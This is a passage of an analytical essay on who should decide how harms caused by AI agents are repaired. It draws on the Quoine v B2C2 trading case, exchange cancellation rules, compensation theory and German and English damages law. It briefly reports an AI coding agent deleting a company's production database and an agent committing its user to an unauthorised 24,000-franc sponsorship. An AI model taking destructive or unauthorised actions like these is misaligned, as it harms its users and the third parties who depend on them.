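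According to 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, Crane described 30 hours of disruption at a small business "serving rental companies across the country". MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds* reports that the outage effectively halted business for some of those companies. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* reports the loss of months of consumer data. Crane and Railway later said they had the data back.

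PocketOS was the agent's user, so the rental businesses were third parties, as were any drivers whose bookings the businesses could not find. Recovering the data was plainly right, but it might not have completed the repair. Suppose that during the outage a rental business worked on paper and gave its last van to a walk-in customer. The recovered database shows that somebody else had reserved the van for that afternoon. If the software treats the old records as current, it will confirm a reservation the business can no longer honour.

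PocketOS could not resolve such a conflict, because it would not know about the paper contract or which driver could more easily wait. It could restore the database for people to read, leave confirmations off for the time being, and let each rental business add what it did during the outage. Each business could then consult its own customers.

### Quoine v B2C2

Reversing a contract can be harder still, because the other party may have gained from the mistake and want to keep the gain. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore and placed most of the standing offers on it. On 13 April 2017 it changed some passwords without making the matching changes to the program that fetched prices from other exchanges. The program stopped placing offers, and the number on the exchange gradually shrank.

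On 19 April the exchange's software calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether, a cryptocurrency, no longer had enough security for their loans, and it automatically bought ether for them at the best available price. The best remaining offers came from B2C2, a trading company whose software defaulted to a price of 10 bitcoins per ether, compared with a market rate of about 0.04, when it found too few offers to calculate a price.

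B2C2 sold 309 ether for 3,092 bitcoins in 13 trades, at about 250 times the market price. Quoine discovered the trades the next day. With strong encouragement from one of the two customers, it cancelled them and reversed the payments without B2C2's consent.

In 2019, a judge held that Quoine had breached its contract by cancelling the trades, and a majority of the Singapore Court of Appeal agreed in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Under Quoine's terms, filling an order was "irreversible", and the court saw no exception for Quoine. A risk statement on Quoine's website had warned that the company might cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but the court held that the statement was not part of the contract because Quoine had uploaded it without alerting users to a change in their terms. The statement would not have covered these trades anyway, since the software had carried out both sides'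 orders as intended.

Quoine also argued that the trades were invalid because of a mistake. Under Singapore law, a contract is void if one party was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other actually knew it. A court may also set a contract aside under equity, a body of principles that lets judges soften strict legal rules, if the other party should have known of the mistake and acted unconscionably.

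Since no human was watching when the programs made the trades, the majority had to decide whose knowledge counted. Both programs were deterministic (the same input always produced the same output), so the majority looked at what the programmer of B2C2's software knew between writing it and the trades. The central question was whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken trader would ever accept the price, and meant to take advantage of this. The majority accepted the trial judge's finding that the price was mainly meant to keep the software working and protect B2C2 in unexpected conditions.

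The majority also held that the two customers had wrongly assumed the exchange would work properly, which was not a mistake about a term of the contract. The programs that set the prices had run as programmed. Because the contracts were valid, the court rejected Quoine's argument that the law should treat B2C2's gain as unjust.

The trial judge treated the cancellation as wrongful but refused to order Quoine to return the coins to B2C2, because the price of bitcoin had risen so much since the trades that returning them would have caused Quoine substantial hardship. The court left the amount of damages for a separate stage of the case. The choice between returning what was taken and paying money instead also arises outside contracts.

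Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, would have allowed the cancellation. At 6.15 on the morning after the trades, B2C2 had emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance took this as evidence that any reasonable trader who saw the trades would have recognised a fundamental error. In Mance's view, courts should ask what such a trader would have thought, because people do not agree to be bound by an obvious malfunction just by using computers to trade.

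Even under this more generous approach, reliance could prevent a reversal. Mance favoured reversal partly because nobody had suggested that it would harm B2C2 or a third party. If B2C2's software had resold the bitcoins to an innocent buyer at a normal price, a court could have refused to set the original trade aside.

Before Quoine reversed the trades, B2C2's software had sold roughly 1,000 of the bitcoins, slightly under a third, on nine other exchanges. Nobody argued that these sales should prevent the reversal, so the dissent did not need to determine how much they mattered. They show why even a party with a large windfall may lose something in a reversal, since B2C2 had to cover them from its own holdings once Quoine took the bitcoins back.

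### Fixed rules for cancelling trades

Stock exchanges have tried to decide in advance which mistaken trades they will cancel. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, the prices of many US shares fell sharply and quickly recovered. According to the US securities regulator, the SEC (2010), exchanges cancelled trades at prices at least 60% above or below their earlier level. Their rules set lower minimum thresholds but let them choose a higher one after the event. Traders did not know which of their trades would stand, and BATS, one of the exchanges, attributed the delay to the time the exchanges took to settle on a percentage.

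The SEC then approved a trial of new rules that removed much of this discretion. For the most important situations, the rules fixed how far a trade's price had to be from a reference price before exchanges would cancel it:

| Situation | Distance from the reference price |
|---|---|
| Sharp move triggers a trading pause in one share | 10% for shares up to $25, 5% for shares from $25 to $50, 3% for dearer shares |
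| Possible errors in 5 to 19 securities within five minutes | 10% |
| Possible errors in 20 or more securities within five minutes | 30% |

The exchanges kept some freedom, for example to choose a different reference price in unusual conditions. They could also depart from the usual percentages after a malfunction, but only if the fault was in an exchange's system, not a trader's.

Four commenters told the SEC they would rather adjust the price of a mistaken trade than cancel it. They had in mind traders who buy shares in one place and sell similar ones elsewhere to balance the risk. Cancelling the purchase leaves such a trader with the risk from the sale, as happened to B2C2 with the bitcoins its software had resold. Adjusting the price would be a kind of forward correction. In Quoine's case, it would have left B2C2 with about 12 bitcoins and the customers with the ether.

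Another commenter worried that someone could cause one extra erroneous trade to push an event from the 10% threshold to the 30% threshold. The SEC approved the rules as a first step and promised to keep working on the exchanges' procedures.

Clear rules soon proved expensive for the trading firm Knight Capital. On 1 August 2012 a programming error at the firm sent out millions of unintended orders in nearly 150 stocks, according to *In Knight Capital fiasco, a flurry of rule changes* (Gandel, 2012). Knight first estimated that it had lost $440 million in 45 minutes. *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (Los Angeles Times, 2013) later put the loss at more than $460 million.

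Knight wanted to cancel many of the trades, but the SEC held to the rules introduced after the flash crash, according to newspaper reporting relayed in *Please Tell the Regulators That There Was A Wall St Created Financial Crash* (2012), by the advocacy group Better Markets. SEC chair Mary Schapiro said that clearly defined rules on which trades exchanges could cancel had given the market certainty (law firm CMS, *SEC: Statement on Knight Capital Group trading issue*, 2012).

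Knight's trading partners could therefore rely on most of their trades even though the error was obvious. The rules also left much of the cost with Knight, which could have prevented the error. The SEC (2013) found that the company lacked adequate safeguards against erroneous orders.

### The supplier's materials

The firm's agent ordered 500 units instead of 50, and the supplier has already bought materials for all of them. Suppose the materials cost 8 euros per unit. The supplier has spent 3,600 euros on materials for the 450 surplus units and can resell them for 2,100 euros, so cancelling the surplus would leave it with a loss of 1,500 euros. It would also lose an expected profit of 3 euros per unit, or 1,350 euros.

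If the firm followed the Singapore judges' reasoning, it would first ask whether the order is valid, and would look at what the supplier knew. The judgment is only a guide, since other countries' laws differ and a modern AI agent may respond to the same input in different ways. The firm's mistake is more relevant than that of Quoine's customers because the quantity is a term of the order. If the supplier realised that the firm meant 50 and bought the materials anyway, the firm would have a strong case for cancelling.

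If the supplier reasonably assumed that the firm had won a large project, the order probably stands. Even Mance's approach would then help the firm little, because an order ten times the usual size is less obviously wrong than a price 250 times the market rate, and the supplier has spent money relying on the order. The firm would have to ask the supplier to agree to cancel. It might offer 1,500 euros for the materials, while the supplier could hold out for 2,850 euros to cover its lost profit as well.

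Now suppose the firm and the supplier had agreed on a rule before the firm let its agent place orders. If an order is more than five times the average of earlier ones, the firm may cancel the excess free of charge for two hours. After that, the firm may still cancel but must pay the supplier's net loss on materials. The supplier knows to wait two hours before buying anything for such an order. If the firm notices the error the next day, it pays 1,500 euros, and the supplier has no claim to the lost profit.

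The rule would treat some similar mistakes very differently. If the agent had ordered 240 units, less than five times the usual 50, the firm would have no right to cancel. The firm could still negotiate with the supplier, but the supplier would not have to accept any offer.

### Consent or rules fixed in advance

A major advantage of a fixed rule is that people who know it in advance can decide how much to rely on a transaction. A supplier can wait before buying materials or charge more for large orders. People can also agree on a fair rule more easily before anyone knows who will gain from a mistake. After the trades on Quoine's exchange, for example, B2C2 stood to lose about 3,080 bitcoins by consenting to a correction.

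However, the people who depend on the rule must know that it applies. Quoine's risk statement did not meet this requirement because users had no reason to think it changed their contract. The term that made trades irreversible did bind both sides, but it made no exception for even a glaring error. A published limit on how far prices could stray, with a short deadline for cancellation, would probably have served traders better.

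Case-by-case consent suits the delivery plan because the people concerned are few and easy to reach, and their edits depend on the deletion in different ways. The firm could not have learned from any percentage or deadline that the fitter's sketch contained a missing doorway. Consent is harder to obtain when many people are involved or when one of them can demand a lot in return for agreeing. The firm can reduce this problem by asking contractors only about their own work, so that the haulier has a say about the van but cannot veto the return of the drawings.

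For most agents, a rule can combine the two approaches by allowing automatic reversal for a short time, before others are likely to have relied on the action, and requiring consent or payment afterwards. The deadline should depend on how fast others act. Two hours may be reasonable for a supplier of machine parts but far too long on an exchange where software can resell a purchase within seconds.

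The party that made the mistake should not decide alone whether to reverse it once it knows the result. It will tend to underestimate how much the people who would lose by the reversal have relied on the action, and it may not even know about them. Where strangers share a service, its operator can often set the rule. The gym could restore a wrongly cancelled place on the waiting list at any time until the next person accepts a place in the class. After that, it could let that person keep the place and offer the next one to the person whose waiting-list place was cancelled.

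## How far the harmed person may choose the remedy

If the firm should not decide alone whether to reverse its agent's mistake, the obvious people to ask are those who lost by it. Legal systems commonly let the harmed person choose the remedy within limits. Without limits, the designer could demand a repair that costs the firm far more than the drawings were worth to anyone. Most of the disagreement is about where the limits should lie.

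### A duty to a particular person

Corrective justice concerns putting right a wrong between two people. In Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*, the judge tries to restore the equality that the wrong upset, regardless of which of the two is the better person. Modern theorists such as Ernest Weinrib infer that the particular wrongdoer owes repair to the particular victim. Giving the value of the lost drawings to a hospital might do more good than paying the designer, but the firm would still owe the designer the same amount.

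Philosophers call this a directed duty, a duty that one person owes to another. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that the person who holds a right controls the matching duty. The right-holder may release the other person in advance, decide whether to enforce the duty after a breach, and give up any compensation owed for the breach. So the designer can tell the firm to forget about the drawings, and the firm then owes the designer nothing more. The customers cannot do this on the designer's behalf.

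States have similar powers when other states wrong them. According to James Crawford's third report on state responsibility, which the United Nations issued in 2000, a state injured by the breach of an ordinary obligation between two states may in effect forgive the breach, waive the right to invoke its consequences, or ask only that the other state stop and behave properly in future.

The power to let someone off does not include the power to demand anything one likes. If a friend loses a borrowed book, its owner may forgive the loss or agree to accept a dinner instead, but cannot insist that the friend paint the kitchen. Similarly, the designer has a good claim to get the drawings back and may refuse a substitute, but that does not mean the firm must spend whatever it takes to recover them. The power to waive a duty also does not determine how much money would make up for the drawings if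 they are gone for good.

### What would make up for the loss

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick counts a payment as full compensation for another person's act if it leaves the victim, by their own standards, no worse off than they would have been without the act and the payment. If the designer would be equally content with the drawings or with 1,000 euros in their place, then 1,000 euros is full compensation, even if someone else would produce similar drawings for 300 euros.

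Nozick also saw that such a payment can leave the victim with less than a voluntary sale would have brought. The firm might, for example, have stood to gain 1,800 euros by removing the drawings from the plan. If it had asked first, the designer could have bargained for part of that gain, and they might have agreed on a price of 1,400 euros. If it instead deleted the drawings and paid 1,000 euros afterwards, it would keep the whole surplus of 800 euros. A firm that may always pay later therefore has less reason to make its agent ask first.

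Two payments can leave the designer equally content and still be different kinds of compensation. In *Theories of compensation*, Goodin (2010) treats compensation as a way of righting what would otherwise be a wrongful injury, and distinguishes two kinds. Means-replacing compensation gives people equivalent means to the ends they already had. Ends-displacing compensation helps them pursue other ends, in the hope of leaving them just as well off overall.

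If the designer needed the drawings to win a commission, the firm could replace the means by paying for new drawings before the deadline. Offering a holiday in Portugal would displace the end, because it would give the designer a different benefit in place of the commission. Goodin considers replacing the means better because it lets people carry on with the lives they had planned. The designer might prefer the holiday and may accept it, but the firm doesn't know which of the designer's plans matter most, so it should not impose the holiday.

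*The Irreplaceability of Place* argues that when residents of small island states lose their homeland, they lose a place that is irreplaceable because of its historical, personal and sacred value. On this account, both kinds of compensation are inadequate, impossible or inappropriate, and offering people other ends may add to the harm. An agent could cause an irreplaceable loss on a smaller scale if it cleared out a shared folder and deleted the only recording of a dead parent's voice. The family may well find an offer of 200 euros insulting, and should be free to refuse it and ask for an honest explanation.

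### Three rules for taking something from its owner

In *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, Calabresi and Melamed (1972) asked how a legal system should protect an entitlement, which is whatever it awards to one side when people's interests conflict. The designer's right to keep a file is an entitlement. The paper describes three rules, which differ in whose valuation of the entitlement counts.

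Under a property rule, anyone who wants the entitlement must buy it at a price its holder accepts. The designer may set that price by their own valuation or refuse to sell.

Under a liability rule, someone may take or destroy the entitlement by paying a sum that a court or other official body sets. If the court sets 300 euros, the designer cannot get more by saying the drawings were worth 1,000.

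An inalienability rule forbids a transfer even if both sides want it, so neither side's valuation counts. Similarly, a firm has a duty to report certain data leaks to the authorities, and its customers cannot release it from that duty in return for 50 euros each.

Different rules can apply to the same thing in different circumstances. In Calabresi and Melamed's example, a homeowner can refuse to sell to a private buyer, must accept an official price if the government takes the house for a public purpose, and cannot make a binding sale while drunk.

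A property rule respects what people really want, but it can block a worthwhile sale when many owners must agree. Calabresi and Melamed illustrate this with a tract of land called Guidacres. Its 1,000 owners each value their parcel at $8,000, or $8 million in total. The 100,000 residents of the neighbouring town would each pay $100 to turn the land into a park, or $10 million in total. But each owner has a reason to overstate the value of their parcel in the hope of gaining part of the $2 million difference. If enough of them hold out for more than $10,000, the sale fails, and an official price removes this problem.

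Accidents provide another reason for liability rules. Drivers cannot negotiate in advance with everyone they might injure, so a property rule would stop people from driving. This reason is weaker for many of the harms that agents do. The drawings carried the designer's name, and the firm could have asked for permission to delete them in one message. The case for a property rule before the deletion is therefore strong. Once the drawings are gone, it is less clear that the designer should have as strong a veto over the repair.

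An official price may differ from what the property is worth to its owner. If several owners have sold identical parcels for $10,000 and another says that hers is worth $12,000, she may be bluffing or may be sentimentally attached to the land. Calabresi and Melamed accept that officials usually cannot tell which is true, so officials pay what the land is worth to people in general, knowing that this may be too little or too much.

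### The price of one drawing

Suppose the agent also deleted one drawing that had no backup. Another designer would draw an equivalent for 300 euros. The owner values the original at 1,000 euros because it includes notes from a site visit and has helped to win new clients. A data-recovery company could retrieve it from the firm's disk for 700 euros.

Recovery is worthwhile because it costs 700 euros and saves something worth 1,000 to the designer. If the designer may insist on recovery, the firm will pay the 700. The firm would offer up to 700 to avoid it, but the designer would not accept less than 1,000, so they would not reach a deal.

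If the firm may pay the market price instead, it will pay 300 and leave the designer 700 worse off. Supporters of liability rules often argue that these rules move an entitlement to whoever values it most. *Rethinking Legal Rights* (1986) describes this argument, in which people who value an entitlement more than its holder does can compel a transfer and pay damages. The argument fails here because the damages are too low. Having the sheet is worth 1,000 to the designer and avoiding the recovery is worth 700 to the firm, yet the firm can avoid the recovery by paying 300.

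The designer could still recover the sheet by adding 400 euros to the firm's 300 and hiring the recovery company, but would then lose 400 euros because of the firm's mistake. This matches Calabresi and Melamed's point that people who can bargain easily will reach an efficient result under either rule, but the rule still determines who is richer afterwards.

Now suppose the disk is badly damaged and recovery would cost 5,000 euros. Nobody should spend that much to save a sheet worth 1,000. But if the designer may insist on recovery, the firm will pay anything below 5,000 to avoid it, while the designer will accept anything above 1,000. If they settle halfway between, the designer receives 3,000 euros for a loss of 1,000.

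| Rule | Recovery costs 700 euros | Recovery costs 5,000 euros |
|---|---|---|
| The designer may insist on recovery | The firm recovers the sheet for 700 | The firm pays the designer between 1,000 and 5,000 |
| The firm must recover the sheet or pay what it is worth to the designer | The firm recovers the sheet for 700 | The firm pays the designer 1,000 |
| The firm must recover the sheet or pay the market price | The firm pays the designer 300 | The firm pays the designer 300 |

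The range in the first row depends little on what the designer lost. The designer can ask for more when the disk is more badly damaged. Bargaining can also fail. If the designer demands 4,900 euros and the firm refuses because it thinks the designer is bluffing, the firm may end up paying 5,000 for the recovery.

The middle row gives the best result in both columns, but it depends on a figure that only the designer knows. If the firm must accept whatever figure the designer names, the designer can name 4,999 euros, and the rule becomes as open to abuse as a right to insist. If a court estimates the figure from market prices, the result moves closer to 300.

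Giving the designer a choice between recovery and an officially set payment does not solve this problem. *Optional Law in Property* describes a debate about related arrangements called put options, which let the holder force the other side to buy at a set price. Some writers consider put options better than property rules, while several property scholars want property rules to remain the default. For the sheet, such an option guarantees the designer at least the set payment but does not stop the designer from insisting on a recovery that costs 5,000, so the law needs a separate limit on the right to restoration.

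### Restoration in German law

*BGHZ 115, 364* (1991), a judgment of Germany's highest civil court, the Bundesgerichtshof, explains how two sections of the German Civil Code work together. By default, section 249 requires the wrongdoer to bring about the situation that would exist if the harmful event had not happened. Someone whose property is damaged may arrange the repair and demand the money needed for it. Under section 251, the wrongdoer pays for the lost value instead if restoration is impossible, insufficient, or disproportionately expensive.

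The case concerned a badly damaged car, which its owner repaired at their own repair business for 93,396 marks. A lower court had allowed only 75,000 marks, its figure for the cost of a replacement. The Bundesgerichtshof allowed the full repair cost, plus 5,000 marks for the value the car had lost despite the repair. It reasoned that people have an interest in keeping the car they know, so they may spend somewhat more on repairing it than a replacement would cost. As a guideline, the repair may cost up to 130% of the replacement value, provided the owner actually carries it out.

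This condition tests an owner's claim to value the item itself. Somebody who only wants money gains nothing by pretending to be attached to an old car, because the extra 30% must be spent on repairing it. A court that cannot observe how much the designer values the sheet can still check whether the designer has paid a recovery company to retrieve it.

The 130% guideline would not cover the 700-euro recovery, since 130% of 300 euros is 390. But the judges described the guideline as a recommended value for cars and said courts may raise or lower it, and a sheet with handwritten notes is harder to replace than a car. German law is even more generous to the owners of injured animals, because under section 251 the cost of treating an animal is not disproportionate merely because it far exceeds the animal's value.

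The harmed person has more freedom to choose the result than the method. If several methods would restore the situation equally well, the owner must in principle choose the cheapest, but need not make sacrifices for the wrongdoer's benefit. In contracts to produce something, section 635 in *Title 9. Contract to produce a work and similar contracts*, a translation of part of the code, lets the customer demand that the contractor fix a defect, but the contractor chooses whether to repair the work or make it again. By analogy, the designer could insist on getting the sheet back, while the firm chose the recovery company.

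A German case about lost files comes closer to the designer's situation. In March 1997, the 12-year-old son of a freelancer tried to install a game on a computer at an engineering office. Shortly afterwards, most of the files on the disk were unusable. They included plans for industrial control systems, which the office needed whenever a client wanted to repair or rebuild one. A court held father and son liable for 70% of the damage. The engineer bore the rest because there were no backups.

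The first court awarded the engineer about 347,000 euros, based on the cost of recreating the files. The appeal court cut this to 322 euros for a new hard disk. It considered the cost of recreating the files disproportionate and found that the engineer had not given enough detail about the work done on them in the following ten years. In 2008 the Bundesgerichtshof sent the case back for a new decision, in a judgment that the legal publisher Haufe reproduces as *Verlust von Daten auf betrieblich genutztem Computer* ("Loss of data on a computer used for business").

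The court distinguished between copying files and recreating them. Typing in plans that survive on paper counts as restoration, but recreating a unique intellectual or creative work does not necessarily. If restoration is impossible, the owner can claim only the value of what is lost. Under this approach, the firm would have to restore whatever it could recover from a backup or a damaged disk. The designer could claim the value of the five days' work that exists nowhere else, but probably not the cost of redrawing it as a form of restoration.

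That value may still be substantial. According to the judgment, a court must consider how much the missing files disrupt the business and what the owner has already spent on replacing them. The hours employees work to reconstruct files count even if the owner paid them nothing extra.

The court also held that a defendant who wants to pay money instead of restoring the files must prove that restoration is impossible or disproportionate, although the owner has to supply facts that only the owner can know. The same rule seems right for agents, because the firm holds the disk, the backups and the agent's log. If the firm says that recovery would cost 5,000 euros, it should have to produce the quote.

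### Choice and proportion between states

An injured state's choice of remedy has similar limits. Article 35 of the United Nations' *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) excuses the responsible state from restitution that is impossible or wholly disproportionate. Practical or legal difficulties alone do not excuse it, so under the same rule the firm could not refuse to restore the sheet merely because its backup system was hard to use.

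According to Crawford's report, an earlier draft also excused the responsible state from restitution that would seriously jeopardise its political independence or economic stability, if the injured state would not suffer similarly without restitution. Article 35 has no such separate exception. A comparable exception for firms could help a small business whose agent caused a very expensive loss, but it would also give firms with little money a reason to take more risks with other people's property.

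Article 37 covers satisfaction, which includes acknowledging the breach, expressing regret and apologising formally. Satisfaction must not be out of proportion to the injury or take a form that humiliates the responsible state. The requirement of proportion therefore applies to acknowledgement as well as to expensive restoration, even though an apology may cost nothing.

### The swimming pool that was too shallow

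In *Ruxley Electronics and Construction Ltd v Forsyth* (1995), the House of Lords considered a remedy that would have cost far more than it was worth. Forsyth had ordered a garden swimming pool with a maximum depth of 7 feet 6 inches. The builders made it 6 feet 9 inches at its deepest point, and only 6 feet where people would dive. The trial judge found the pool safe for diving and saw no evidence that the missing depth had reduced its value. The only practicable way to get the right depth was to demolish the pool and build another for £21,560.

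The conventional measures of damages would have given Forsyth either the £21,560 cost of rebuilding or the reduction in market value, which was nothing. The trial judge instead awarded him £2,500 for loss of amenity, meaning the lost enjoyment of a deeper pool. The Court of Appeal raised the award to the full £21,560, reasoning that only rebuilding would give Forsyth what he had ordered. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, restored the £2,500.

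One of the judges, Lord Jauncey, held that a personal preference may affect what counts as a reasonable remedy but cannot determine the loss by itself. He used the example of a homeowner who orders a row of blue bricks low in a wall and gets yellow ones. The owner has lost the pleasure of seeing blue bricks, which is worth less than the cost of tearing down the house.

Lord Mustill was more sympathetic to unusual tastes. People often pay for features that add nothing to a property's selling price, and if builders could ignore those features without paying anything, part of their promise would be worthless. He called the extra value to the customer a "consumer surplus" and argued that courts should compensate for it even though they cannot measure it precisely. In his view, neither the builder nor the court may replace the customer's expectations with what ordinary people consider sensible.

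The trial judge was not convinced that Forsyth would rebuild the pool, which also mattered. If he had received £21,560 and kept the pool as it was, the money would have far exceeded his loss. Lord Jauncey explained that courts are not normally concerned with how people spend their damages, but that a person's intentions can help show how much they have lost. The Bundesgerichtshof used similar reasoning in 1986 when it refused to award the cost of scar-removal surgery to someone who did not intend to have it, as summarised in the University of Texas School of Law's *Tort Law*.

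The English approach suggests paying the designer the sheet's market price of 300 euros, plus something for its special value to the designer, rather than spending 5,000 euros to recover it. The total may be close to the 1,000 euros in the middle row of the table. But *Ruxley* gives little guidance on the exact sum, because the builders did not challenge the £2,500 award on appeal. The designer's award should probably be larger in proportion, since Forsyth still had a usable pool and the designer has lost the sheet altogether.

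English courts also limit what harmed people can recover by requiring them to take "all reasonable steps to mitigate the loss", a phrase from an earlier case that the House of Lords quoted in *Ruxley*. Suppose one of the firm's customers has hired a crane for the wrong delivery date. If the firm's correction arrives at two o'clock and the customer could cancel the crane free of charge until four but doesn't, the firm need not pay for it. The customer would not have to cancel if that meant losing a more valuable booking, because the duty covers only reasonable steps.

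### Demands that are too high

The clearest objection to letting harmed people choose is that the designer could ask for 4,900 euros. One reply is that the firm alone is to blame, since its agent deleted the sheet. That is a good reason to make the firm pay for the whole loss, but not to let the payment depend on how badly the disk is damaged.

A limit on the cost of recovery removes most of the designer's leverage. Suppose the sheet is worth 1,000 euros to the designer, and the firm may refuse any recovery that costs more than twice that. If recovery costs 5,000 euros, the designer can no longer threaten to insist on it. If it costs 1,500, the designer can still hold out for between 1,000 and 1,500, so the firm may still overpay. A lower limit would reduce overpayment further but would more often deny people things they truly want back.

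Any such limit still requires an estimate of what the sheet is worth to the designer. Evidence from before the deletion is most useful, because the designer had no reason to exaggerate then. The designer may have insured the sheet, turned down an offer for it or charged clients to use it. Firms that regularly handle other people's work could also agree on values in advance.

### Demands that are too low

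Harmed people may also ask for too little. A designer who is behind with the rent may accept 150 euros today for a sheet worth 1,000. Calabresi and Melamed note that how much people will pay depends on how rich they are, and the same applies to how much they will accept. A firm that paid each victim the lowest sum that person would accept would therefore tend to pay poor people less than rich people for the same harm.

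Hardship can also change what people want. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) examines how people come to prefer what they can get. A freelancer whose clients have ignored every complaint for years may ask only for a promise that the harm won't happen again, without considering compensation. The request is sincere, but it is weak evidence of what the freelancer lost.

Tests that rely on what people spend have the same flaw. In the German case about the lost files, the engineer had reconstructed only around 300 of them in ten years, or about 10%. The engineer said there was no money to reconstruct more than the files clients demanded. A court that looked only at the spending might conclude that the other files were not worth much. The condition that a car owner must have the repair done likewise favours owners who can pay the garage before the wrongdoer pays them.

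Forbidding people from settling for less than an official standard could leave some of them worse off. If a court cancelled the designer's 150-euro settlement, for example, the designer might lose the flat before receiving anything more. Such a ban is a form of the paternalism Calabresi and Melamed discuss, which assumes that others sometimes know better than a person what will make that person better off.

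Regulating what the firm offers would be better. The firm should have to offer at least the standard amount, pay any undisputed part at once, and explain what else the designer could claim. The designer could still take less, or ask for an apology instead of money, but would know what was available. A short withdrawal period would protect people who agreed while still upset or under pressure.

Contract law already protects people from the worst bargains. Section 138 of the German Civil Code (*Bürgerliches Gesetzbuch*) voids a transaction if someone exploits another person's predicament, inexperience or weakness of will to obtain a conspicuously disproportionate advantage. It could help a desperate designer who signed away a large claim for very little. In principle, it could also help a firm that agreed to an absurd demand because it faced ruin, but not one that simply bargained badly.

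### Revenge and harm to other people

Some demands are meant to hurt the wrongdoer. The designer might want the firm to dismiss the employee who set up the agent, or to publish that employee's name and photograph. Lord Bridge, another of the judges in *Ruxley*, stressed that damages for breach of contract are not meant to punish anyone. Other parts of the law do punish wrongdoers, but a court makes the decision and the accused gets a chance to respond.

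Angry demands can still have a good purpose. If the designer wants the firm to tell everyone who uses the plan that its agent deleted the drawings, the firm may find this embarrassing, but the notice protects the designer from blame. The firm should ask what each demand would put right. The notice corrects a false impression that users of the plan may have, but a photograph of the employee would add nothing to that correction.

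Dismissing the employee would also put the burden of the repair on a third person. The designer can give up only their own claims, and exchange them only for things that belong to the firm. If restoring the drawings would destroy a contractor's later work, the contractor also has a claim. In a dispute over forests in Central Rhodopia, an arbitrator refused to order their return, partly because other people had since acquired rights in them.

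The designer's choice can still stand when it inconveniences others. The customers would like drawings for the next deliveries, but they have no right to use faulty ones under the designer's name. The firm can give them delivery instructions in some other form while the designer prepares new drawings. A third party's objection should override the choice only if the repair would endanger that person or take away something they have a right to.

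When harmed people and wrongdoers agree on a repair in a guided meeting, courts sometimes override the agreement for similar reasons. If many people have claims against the same limited funds, one person's choice of remedy can also leave less for the others.

### Limits that override the choice and limits that price it

Some of these limits prevent the designer from getting a remedy at all, while others only determine how much of it the firm must pay for. Forsyth's case is an example of the second kind. The court refused to award him the cost of rebuilding his swimming pool, but he could still have rebuilt it by putting the £2,500 towards the work and paying the other £19,060 himself.

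| Limit | What happens to the designer's choice |
|---|---|
| Nobody can recover the sheet | The choice falls away, and the firm pays its value |
| The remedy would violate another person's rights | The designer must choose something else |
| The demand would only punish or humiliate | The firm may refuse it |
| The firm has a duty that the designer cannot waive, such as reporting a leak | The firm must carry out the duty whatever the designer prefers |
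| Recovery costs far more than the sheet is worth | The designer may have it by paying the difference |
| A cheaper method would work equally well | The firm pays only the cost of the cheaper one |
| The designer let the loss grow or kept no copies | The firm pays less |

If recovery costs 5,000 euros and the sheet is worth 1,000 to the designer, the firm should pay 1,000. The designer could then add 4,000 and have the sheet recovered without harming anyone. Few people would do this, but the option protects anyone whose attachment is much stronger than a court believes. It also removes the reason to bluff, because the designer would be spending their own money.

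The designer can make this choice only if the firm cooperates. Any further use of the disk may overwrite what is left of the deleted file, so the firm should stop using it until the designer has decided. It should also let the recovery company examine the disk under conditions that protect other people's data. If the firm wipes the disk first, nobody can recover the file, even at the designer's expense. A court would then have good reason to doubt the firm's estimate of the cost of recovery, and to settle any uncertainty about the sheet's value in the designer's favour.

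## What the user and the companies behind the agent may decide

The designer can choose to recover a lost drawing only if the firm stops using the disk, and most repairs depend similarly on the user. The firm has the money, the records and the passwords, and it will often be the first to learn what its agent did. Some decisions about repair are properly the firm's, but it has to make others only because nobody else can.

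### The firm's own claims

The firm has a claim to control its own money. It may ask for evidence of a loss, refuse to pay more than it owes and choose the cheaper of two equally good repairs. It may also be generous. Desai and Riedl mention a company whose AI customer service tools quoted wrong prices, which the chief executive honoured.

This control does not extend to what the firm owes other people. If the firm gives its agent a repair budget of 1,000 euros, the agent may not spend more, but the budget does not reduce what the firm owes a customer who lost 3,000 euros.

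Users can also be pressed to pay for promises they never authorised. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) recounts a *New York Times* report about Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Overnight, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship for 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman said he could not pay, and the organisers threatened to bar him from the event. He eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. In Yao's view, Heyneman had authorised the agent to arrange access but not to commit him to a major payment.

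The firm's claim to privacy covers its prices, its other clients and the names of its employees. When information concerns both the firm and a customer, a workable test for disclosing it is whether the customer needs it to prevent or prove a loss. By this test, customers may learn which of their details leaked, but not which employee set up the agent.

The firm may also take legal advice before it accepts liability. It can tell the customer at once that its agent emailed the wrong date. Whether it must pay for the customer's crane is a legal question that it can leave open, because it might not be liable if the customer could have cancelled the crane in time. It may not protect itself by deleting the agent's log or insisting that the date was right.

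Finally, the firm should word its own apology. A forced apology is usually worth little, and a firm has good reason to object if its agent apologises to 40 people in its name without asking. But a correction is different. If contractors think the designer left the plan unfinished, the firm should tell them what happened even if it doesn't feel sorry.

### Contracts that outsiders never signed

The firm might argue that it accepted the risk of mistakes when it agreed to the vendor's terms of use. But under the rule of privity, only the parties to a contract can ordinarily enforce it or be bound by it. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), summarises how more than 20 members of the country's legal community applied this and other rules to agents.

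Because of privity, the customers generally cannot enforce a promise that the vendor made only to the firm, such as a promise to pay for data leaks. Privity also prevents the firm and the vendor from signing away what either of them owes the customers. IMDA gives the example of terms under which users "remain responsible for actions by the agent". Such a clause can help determine whether the vendor or the user finally bears a loss, but it does not change how much the outsider has lost.

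Disclaimers can still hurt outsiders indirectly. The Singapore group noted that a disclaimer might affect whether a company owed anyone a duty of care, or how far that duty went. It also worried that every company in the chain might disclaim responsibility, leaving the whole risk to the end user, who may be unable to pay. Singapore and some other jurisdictions limit these disclaimers by statute.

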